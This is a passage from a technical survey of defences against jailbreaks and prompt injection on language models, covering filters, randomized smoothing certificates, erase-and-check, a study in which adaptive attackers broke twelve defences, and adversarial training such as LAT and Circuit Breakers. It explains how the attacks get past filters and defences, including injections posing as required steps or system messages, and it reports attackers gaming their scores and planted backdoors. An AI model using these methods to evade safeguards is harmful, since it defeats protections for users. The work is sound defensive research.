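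The suffix helped less on HarmBench, a broader set of 400 requests with its own judge, where it lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 only from 33.8% to 31.2%. PAIR was one of the attacks used to optimize the suffix, so an unfamiliar attack can't explain the difference. Averaged over six attacks, the suffix lowered GPT-4's rate from 19.2% to 15.7%. The drop was larger on the open models, for example from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B.

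### Filters and votes

One simple kind of filter measures perplexity, or how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, and blocks text that scores too high. GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, so their perplexity is high, and the firm can compute perplexity with any small open model. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but it cut the rate for PAIR, whose prompts are in ordinary English, only from 82% to 81%. When they changed GCG to also keep perplexity low, its success rate rose back to 14%.

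Other filters are classifiers, often small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. They can catch attacks in fluent English if the attacks resemble the training examples.

Voting takes advantage of how fragile many attacks are. Robey, Wong and colleagues (*SmoothLLM*, 2023) noticed that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix usually breaks it. Their defence makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each one. It sends the copies to the model, and a judge program classifies each reply as a jailbreak or not. The user gets one of the replies whose classification matches the majority.

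The defence cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1% when it used more than six copies. With two copies, which require only one extra query, the rate fell to 13.9%. Against PAIR, the defence roughly halved the success rate on Vicuna and on GPT-4.

The arithmetic of voting explains the difference. Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the defence succeeds with probability

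Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, this comes to 99.4%. With α = 0.3, it is only 15%, which is worse than sending a single altered copy. A vote amplifies whatever usually happens to one copy. Typos ruin a gibberish suffix, but a persuasive story with a few typos in it is still a persuasive story.

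Altering the copies more heavily also damages harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as rewording it.

Robey and colleagues argue that voting makes the attacker do most of the work, because GCG needs thousands of times as many queries to make a suffix as their defence needs to stop it. That seems too favourable to the defender. An attacker can make a suffix once and reuse it, while the firm has to run the extra copies on every request from every customer, nearly all of whom are harmless.

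### What a vote can certify

All the figures so far come from tests of particular attacks. For some kinds of edit, a vote can also give a proof that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image and take the most common label. They prove that this label stays the same under any change to the image below a certain size, which depends on how large the majority is. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so someone who can only query it can use the method.

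Hiding tokens can replace noise of that kind, which makes no sense for tokens. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, worked out the mathematics for hidden pixels, and it carries over directly. For a prompt *x* of *d* tokens, the defence keeps *k* randomly chosen positions, hides the rest, and passes the result to a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The probability, over the random choice of positions, that the filter labels the result "harmful" is p(x).

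Now suppose an attacker replaces ρ of the tokens, which turns *x* into x′. If the random choice misses all ρ of them, the filter sees exactly the same text in both cases and gives the same answer. The two probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the chance of hitting at least one replaced token:

|p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

If p(x) − Δ is above one half, the majority still says "harmful", whichever tokens the attacker picked and whatever they put there.

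For example, take a prompt of 100 tokens and show the filter ten at a time. It calls 900 out of 1,000 random selections harmful. The same kind of binomial bound that applies to a run of clean test results shows, with 99.9% confidence, that p(x) is at least 0.86. For four replaced tokens,

Δ = 1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.348,

and 0.86 − 0.348 = 0.512, so the verdict is safe. For five, Δ is about 0.416, which leaves 0.444, and the guarantee fails. A thousand queries have bought protection against four replaced tokens.

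With a 20-token GCG suffix in a 120-token prompt, Δ stays below one half only if the filter is given at most three tokens at a time. No filter can reliably recognise a request for a weapon from three random tokens. The method works better on images. Levine and Feizi could correctly classify about 97% of handwritten digits from 45 of their 784 pixels, and for the typical digit they could certify the answer against any change to eight pixels.

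Training the filter on incomplete text can ease the problem. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 on prompts with some tokens hidden. They report that the success rate of gradient attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. Their method also changes which tokens the model can attend to, so it can't be used through a text API. A firm could still apply it to an open model and use that model as a filter for a closed one, but the certificate would cover only the filter's verdict, not the closed model.

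The judge that labels the replies can also make mistakes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that the certificate survives this if the judge errs less than half the time. If it is wrong with probability ε in either direction, and the observed share of votes is *q*, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With *q* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.1, *p* is 0.875. Whenever *q* is above one half, *p* is at least as large, so using the observed share is conservative. But the formula assumes the judge's errors are random, and an attacker may be able to cause them on purpose.

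SmoothLLM also comes with a certificate, but a weaker kind. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack always fails once the defence has changed at least *k* characters of the suffix, and calculate how often random changes will alter that many. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the assumption and found that it rarely holds. As more characters change, the attack's success rate falls exponentially but levels off above zero, at around 1% in one of their fits for Llama 2 and 4% in another.

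Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". In their worked case, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, and when they do, the attack works at most 5% of the time. Each copy therefore has at least a 93% chance of resisting the attack, and ten copies together comfortably exceed the 95% target. The 5% figure, though, was measured on GCG suffixes that weren't designed to survive typos. The guarantee also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, so it doesn't cover one who looks for a suffix that survives them better.

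### Erase and check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that provides a guarantee without voting. It removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, up to some limit *d*, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the filter flags any version, the defence rejects the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack if the filter would have caught the request on its own.

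The proof is almost trivial, and it covers every possible suffix up to that length. It also lets the defender work out the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter catches plain harmful requests. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose caught all 120 of its test requests. With a limit of 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version still let through 97% of harmless prompts.

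The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20 extra tokens, the procedure needs 21 checks if the extra tokens can only be a suffix, and about 2,000 if they can form one block anywhere in the prompt. If they can be scattered, it has to try every set of up to 20 tokens, which takes more than 10²⁰ checks. Even with the small classifier, checking a prompt took 28 seconds when the limit was six scattered tokens. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, and Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts got noticeably worse once the block could be anywhere.

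The guarantee also assumes that the attacker only adds text to the original request and leaves its wording intact. PAIR rewrites the request. It might turn a question about explosives into a scene from a novel, and erasing tokens from that scene won't recover the original question. The hidden-token certificate doesn't cover such rewrites either, because they change nearly every token. Both proofs are correct, but they only cover attacks that add or change a limited number of tokens, and an attacker who writes in plain English has no reason to stay within that limit.

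### The test of twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve defences from four families: protective prompts, models trained to resist attacks, filters, and defences that rely on a secret. They distinguished between attackers with white-box access, those who see output scores, and those who see only the finished text. They set only loose limits on computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computation that would take.

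They used four kinds of attacker, which all repeat the same loop of proposing a prompt, scoring the result and revising:

- The gradient attack was GCG, as its inventors described it.
- The reinforcement-learning attack used a language model with no safety training as the attacker. It got five tries at a target per session, with a score after each, and ran 32 sessions per target. Training then adjusted the attacker's own weights to favour whatever had scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper that had proposed the defence.
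- The search attack kept a pool of promising prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on them. A second model read the target's responses and rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text.

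Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model uses software tools to handle email, calendars and messages. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the planted instruction, such as sending an email to the attacker. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench. The table shows the results of the automated attacks. The tests of Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

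| Family | Defence | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Spotlighting | search | 99% |
| Prompts | Prompt Sandwiching | search | 95% |
| Prompts | RPO | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Prompts | RPO | gradient | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | search | 96% |
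| Filters | Protect AI Detector | search | 90% |
| Filters | PromptGuard | search | 94% |
| Filters | Model Armor | search | 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | search | 71% |
| Secrets | Data Sentinel | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secrets | MELON (on Llama-3.3-70B) | search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

**Protective prompts** barely slowed the search. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search succeeded every time and typically needed 13 queries. With Spotlighting, it needed 14. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these injections, because the model does the attacker's task in order to fulfil that request. Contest participants also produced 265 successful attacks on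 Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

Defences trained into the model did no better, and an outsider can't add them to a closed model. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts on something harmful, failed on every request. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, and most successful attacks on the trained defences imitated messages from the system. Against MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search succeeded 96% of the time. All three defences were trained on attacks that their developers had generated in advance, and the new attacks looked different.

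The filter PIGuard held up best of the twelve defences, but it and the Protect AI Detector also reduced the model's usefulness the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence and 39% with either filter in front of it. PromptGuard left the model nearly as useful as before but hardly reduced successful attacks. The successful injections often read like routine office notes, such as a policy of deleting a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A filter that checks such a note out of context can't block it without also blocking many real ones. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

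*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) describes an automated attack that got past the filters on leading commercial models. The attack's only feedback from each query was whether the filter had flagged it, and many queries were flagged along the way.

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on secrets. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that changed the model's task but still let it repeat the key, so a model meant to judge the mood of a message checked it for spam instead. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same data. If the model takes the same action both times, the data must have caused it. An attacker who knows about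 the second run can write an injection that tells the model not to take that action when it is summarising.

### How much weight the results bear

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the defences were tested on different benchmarks and against different attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. The check was needed because their attackers sometimes learned to raise their scores without defeating the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker found that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, but this was not evidence of how well the defence worked.

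The success rates also depend a lot on the underlying model. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models, with or without a defence. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. So Spotlighting may help a model that is already fairly robust, even though it had no measurable effect for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. The models date from 2025, and current ones may well resist more.

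AgentDojo's standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, which makes the model a particularly clear example of the problem with fixed attacks. A defence that did nothing would have recorded a perfect score if a developer had tested it on this model with that injection.

People beat the automated search overall. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The human advantage may therefore come as much from the variety of people's attempts as from their skill, and several independent runs of the search would probably close some of the gap.

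Nasr and colleagues left out defences, such as CaMeL, that have the model plan all its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. An email can then change what the assistant writes in a summary, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox. The researchers excluded these defences because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, which is stronger evidence in their favour than the test produced for any of the twelve. However, a fixed plan rules out many useful tasks in which the model must read something before it can decide what to do. It also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user.

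Not all newer work follows the recommendation to test against every kind of attacker. *Snare* (2026) presents TrapSuffix, a defence that fine-tunes a model to interfere with the search for adversarial suffixes and to make such attacks traceable. Its evaluation includes attackers who change their optimization strategy, but all five attacks optimize suffixes. It therefore doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the request in ordinary English without a suffix, as the reinforcement-learning attacker did against RPO.

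### What the test says about gradients

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly, using search, reinforcement learning or human attackers. One reason they give is that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They also find existing gradient methods slow, computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings. Their judgement is notable because the group includes two of GCG's inventors.

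However, their own experiments provide little direct support for this recommendation. They ran the gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. A two-point gap is no reason to prefer one attack over the other. The recommendation rests mostly on their experience and on earlier competitions in which people outperformed automated attacks.

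The history of RPO provides better evidence of unreliability. Zhou and colleagues had also attacked their own defence with GCG, optimizing against the protective suffix for 500 steps. The attack succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2, and they concluded that the defence held up against adaptive attackers. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but a jump from about 1% to 96% suggests that the result of a gradient attack depends heavily on who runs it and how.

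Some of the attacks used more than plain text, so the results don't show that text alone was always enough. The reinforcement-learning attacks, which produced the 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers and the 98% against RPO, used the target's perplexity on the reply the attacker wanted, which requires log-probabilities. The search attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The clearest evidence that text alone can be enough comes from the search attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and from the human contest. Nasr and colleagues say that, for the search attacks, log-probabilities weren't useful as a score, and that written feedback and a critic's rating worked better.

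Gradients were mostly unnecessary for breaking the defences of 2025, partly because the defences were weak. When search already succeeds 99% of the time, better access can add almost nothing. Gradients could help more against a target that resists search. The best candidate in the study was GPT-5 Mini, but only OpenAI has its weights, so the study can't show whether a white-box attack would have found failures that 800 queries missed.

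The October 2025 test provides little evidence about gradients as a means of defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks also failed for image classifiers, and that only training that searched for new attacks at every step produced meaningful robustness. Such training requires changing the model's weights, and it needs an attack that takes little enough compute to run repeatedly during training. A search that uses dozens of queries and a second language model on each prompt is poorly suited to this.

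## Adversarial training on a model's internal activations

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a model and updates its weights to fix the failures. The attack has to run again after each update because the updated model fails on different inputs. Anyone with an API account can attack a model, but only someone who controls its training can repeat this cycle thousands of times. They can also use access to the internals to attack the activations directly, which takes far less compute than searching for adversarial text.

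### The min-max problem

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a prompt, *y* for the reply the developer wants and δ for a disturbance from an allowed set S. E is the average over the training examples.

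The inner maximization uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the disturbance δ, with the weights θ held fixed, to find changes to δ that increase the loss. The outer minimization uses the gradient with respect to θ, with δ held fixed, to find changes to the weights that reduce it. A backward pass can compute both gradients.

Training can hold the disturbance δ fixed during a tiny weight update, even though the new weights have a new worst disturbance. By Danskin's theorem, the change in δ can be ignored because, at the maximum, a slight shift within the allowed set brings no first-order gain. This argument assumes that the attack found the true worst case. A real attack finds only a fairly bad one, and a model trained against a weak attack may learn to resist little beyond that attack.

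For a language model, the loss usually compares two replies to a harmful request:

L = −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ).

Minimizing the adversarial training loss makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request and less likely to comply. A model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything, so developers usually add a term that rewards good answers to ordinary requests.

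### Why text attacks are slow to train against

R2D2, the training method behind the open model of the same name, uses GCG as its inner attack. To save time, it keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them during training instead of starting each one from scratch. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, which matches five rounds of GCG with 512 candidates tested per round.

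Nearly all of this compute goes into testing candidate token swaps, because the gradient predicts their effects poorly. An attacker can make a change to the embeddings as small as they like, so the gradient predicts its effect reliably and no candidates need testing. Each step of an embedding attack takes one forward and one backward pass.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), proposed by Xhonneux and colleagues, changes the prompt's embeddings in ten steps. Each step moves every number in the embeddings up or down, whichever makes the harmful reply more likely. The total change to a token's embedding can't exceed 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. On one A100 chip, a weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. At those rates, CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes and R2D2's 2,000 updates take about 36 days.

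A variant called CAPO keeps the model useful without training on ordinary conversations. For both the disturbed model and the undisturbed original, it measures the gap between the log-probability of the refusal and that of the harmful reply. It then trains the amount by which the disturbed model's gap exceeds the original's towards a fixed target. Since the target is finite, training does not keep pushing the model further from the original.

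PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to the open model Zephyr-7B when it was trained with CAT, compared with 40% for the R2D2 version. CAPO reduced the success rate of every attack in the main comparison to zero on the small model Phi-3-Mini. These tests used only 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

### Latent adversarial training, step by step

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the disturbance to activations inside the model. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied it to image and language models to defend against failures that the developer hasn't found. Their untargeted attack pushed the model away from the right output without aiming at any particular wrong one. They found that this could improve robustness to new kinds of attack, but they also report cases where robustness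 techniques made a model worse on failures it hadn't trained for.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attack targeted. They split the model into a lower part *f*, which turns text into activations, and an upper part *g*, which turns activations into a reply. They then searched for a change to the activations, δ, that makes *g(f(x) + δ)* produce a specific harmful reply. In their comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

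Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran LAT as a baseline for a defence of their own, and they give the settings in full. Suppose the request is "How do I pick a lock?", the refusal is "I can't help with that" and the harmful reply is "Sure, first insert the tension wrench". Training then goes as follows:

1. The software runs the model on the request and adds a disturbance at four depths: the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.
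2. A backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the disturbance. The weights stay as they are.
3. The software moves the disturbance a small step towards the harmful reply and away from the refusal. If the disturbance is now longer than 6, the software scales it back to that length. With a limit of 6, for example, (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (3.6, 4.8). This is the "projected" part of projected gradient descent, and steps 2 and 3 repeat 16 times.
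4. With the finished disturbance in place, a backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the weights. The software updates them to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, and does this four times.
5. The software moves on to new examples. Training lasts 500 steps.

Training updates a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and leaves the original weights fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of the original 16.8 million.

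Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations at four evenly spaced layers, having found that several layers usually worked better than one. They perturb only the prompt's activations, because the attack and the weight update use different replies. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also train on ordinary conversations or penalize changes from its original predictions on them.

The results on Llama-3-8B separate the effect of the disturbances from that of extra refusal training. The middle column shows training with the two-reply loss and no disturbances. The last column shows the same training with disturbances added to both embeddings and activations.

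| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
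| Relative training compute | none | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training alone removed most of the vulnerability to GCG, but PAIR's success rate rose. Adding the disturbances helped against both attacks and lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points. On Llama-2-7B, LAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, using 9 units of compute on the same scale where R2D2 needed 6,558. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their automatic judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower.

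LAT can also help with failures that no sample of ordinary prompts would reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models, each with a planted backdoor that made it harmful when a prompt contained a secret phrase. They tried to remove the backdoors without using the phrases, and scored the replies with a model that gives higher numbers to safer text. With the phrase "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, one model scored −6.95. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, raised this to −1.27, and adding LAT raised it to 2.78. On all five models, preference training alone left the score below zero.

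Latent adversarial training (LAT) can push a model's activations towards harmful behaviour even when researchers don't know which input would trigger it. A text attack would have had to find the trigger phrase by chance. Researchers still need a rough idea of the behaviour to use LAT, because the attack requires examples of harmful replies as targets.

### Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as an alternative to adversarial training. The method changes what happens inside the model once it has started on a harmful reply, however the user got it to start, so training does not need an inner attack to compute a maximum.

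The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Both read the same harmful text, and the software collects their activations, *h* and *h₀*. The rerouting loss is

max(0, h · h₀ / (|h| |h₀|)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Minimizing the loss turns the new activations until they are perpendicular to the direction that used to lead to harmful text. Because the loss takes the maximum of the cosine and zero, training doesn't go on to make them point the opposite way.

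On ordinary text, a second loss, |h − h₀|, keeps the activations close to their original values. At the start of training, all the weight is on the rerouting loss. Weight then shifts steadily to the second loss until the two are weighted equally at the end.

A model that already refuses harmful requests may not produce the activations that the method needs to reroute. Zou and colleagues address this by removing the requests from the training data and keeping only the harmful replies. The model then processes the text as if something had already bypassed its refusal.

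Circuit Breakers lowered the average success rate across nine attacks and the plain requests from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only slightly with Circuit Breakers, from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00.

### What the training does to usefulness

The developers of both methods report small losses, but Assogba and colleagues trained four models with each method and found much larger losses. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of replies to twelve kinds of jailbreak. IFEval measures whether a model follows simple instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

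| Model | Safety: original | LAT | Circuit Breakers | IFEval: original | LAT | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 83.2 | 65.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 25.7 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 74.3 | 84.5 | 17.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 77.0 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) stopped nearly all harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B but left the model nearly useless. Its MMLU score also dropped from 68.2 to 58.7. With the same settings, Qwen lost less than four points on IFEval but still produced a good deal of harmful output.

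The fixed settings probably explain part of this. Typical activations are larger in some models than in others, so a disturbance of length 6 may affect one model much more than another. Sheshadri and colleagues also found LAT hard to tune and sensitive to the data, the layers and the size of the disturbance. The table is therefore weak evidence about what a carefully tuned LAT could do, but it shows that a developer can't simply copy settings between models.

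Assogba and colleagues' overall verdict on Circuit Breakers seems too harsh. Their combined usefulness score fell close to zero on three of the four models, but it includes the fluency of replies to harmful requests, and Circuit Breakers is supposed to garble those replies. The losses on IFEval are better evidence of damage, and they were severe only on the two Gemma models.

### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 change one part of the min-max procedure and keep the rest. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change the average. CAT gives every example in a batch equal weight, so one example on which the model fails badly can disappear among many on which it does well. Their method, WARDEN, minimizes the worst average loss over all reweightings of the examples that stay within a set distance of equal weights.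 In the version they use, example *i* gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ / τ).

In a batch of four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, the example with the highest loss gets 31% of the weight when τ = 10, close to an equal share of 25%, and 87% when τ = 1. WARDEN can learn τ along with the model's weights or recalculate it for each batch.

Recalculating worked best with CAPO. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the average score on the usefulness tests stayed about the same. On Zephyr-7B, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. The four attacks didn't include PAIR. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting existing examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

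*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for both the attack and the defence. The defence freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer. The attack searches for a disturbance on a smaller copy of the model, then applies it to the full one. The copy omits a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the model's weights. The method chooses which neurons to keep by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which favours neurons that are both active and able to affect the loss.

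Compute per training step fell by 29.6% on average across three models, and the correction had 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model. But the method was less robust than ordinary LAT. On a Llama-3.1-8B model that classified film reviews, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% for ordinary LAT and 58% for R2D2. The correction also has to cover enough of the prompt, because later layers can still draw on uncorrected tokens. On a smaller model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token and 26% when it applied to the last 20. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it isn't clear how well the savings would carry over to a model that writes free text.

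*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) is unusual among the new methods because it uses no harmful requests in training. It uses 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The model learns to reply that it doesn't agree, while a disturbance to its internal activations pushes it to agree. The attack is otherwise much like the one in LAT, with the same limit of 6 on the size of the disturbance and the same 16 search steps. Thirty rounds of training take minutes on one GPU.

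On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rates of plain harmful requests and five jailbreak methods to nearly zero. The model also refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that only sound harmful, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for a LAT model with a similar attack success rate.

The control experiments make it doubtful that the model has acquired a better character. Training on shuffled or even inverted answers eventually made the model resist harmful requests too, though it harmed the model's general abilities much more. Every example in the main version also has the same reply, so the model may partly be learning to disagree with whatever sounds bad. Merzouk and colleagues do not establish how the method works, and they did not design an attack specifically against it.

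### Does the robustness carry over to text?

Resistance to small internal disturbances doesn't imply resistance to the prompts people write. In CAT's settings for Mistral-7B, the disturbance to a token's embedding is at most 5% of the average embedding length. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens have average length and are at right angles, they are about 1.4 times that length apart, or 28 times the limit. Training within the limit would then never reach a different token, so it wouldn't cover a request rewritten as a scene from a novel. Similarly, a rewritten prompt may produce activations far outside the region that training covered, and much of that region may not correspond to any text.

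Some robustness does carry over, though, and the disturbances seem to be responsible. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on the small model Gemma without the attack, robustness didn't improve. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and the loss under GCG across versions of Gemma. This isn't conclusive, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what one would get from only four data points. Sheshadri and colleagues' improvement on PAIR is better evidence, because PAIR's prompts look nothing like a small disturbance.

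These methods also have clear failures. PAIR still had high success rates on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, like R2D2, tended to refuse commands and accept polite questions. R2D2 refused to tell a story when ordered to, but would explain how to build a bomb if the request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. Sheshadri and colleagues broke their own LAT model with a manually written prompt that presented a question about incendiary weapons as history homework.

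Circuit Breakers has fared worse under retesting. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% success with attacks on the embeddings, and text attacks also reached 100% in the October 2025 test. That test didn't include LAT or CAT, so its results don't show whether either would have withstood the same attacks.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortcomings of targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) to the narrowness of its attack. The attack pushes the model towards one prepared harmful reply per request, typically a straightforward answer. Real jailbreaks may elicit the harmful content as a role-play, a computer program or a text in another language, forms that the training doesn't include.

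Chen and colleagues address this by searching for a set of disturbances at once, with no target reply. The software adds each disturbance at an early layer and measures the average shift it causes at a later one. It then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.4, while two perpendicular ones give 2. The search therefore favours disturbances whose effects are large and differ from one another. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful replies during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards.

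More varied disturbances address half of the objection, since they should cover more of the ways a model can misbehave. But the search still starts from the activations of a plain harmful request. Developers can find out whether the training covers a particular rewritten prompt only by attacking the trained model with text.

### What an outsider can do through an API

None of these methods works through a text interface, and Merzouk and colleagues say this is why they experimented only on open models. A surrogate doesn't help much either, because a disturbance is a list of numbers that has meaning only inside the model that produced it, whereas an attacker can paste a text jailbreak found on an open model into a closed one. Even a close copy of the model can be a poor substitute. When He and colleagues removed half of the MLP neurons from their copy instead of a quarter, the disturbances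 it found helped so little that GCG succeeded against the trained model 89% of the time.

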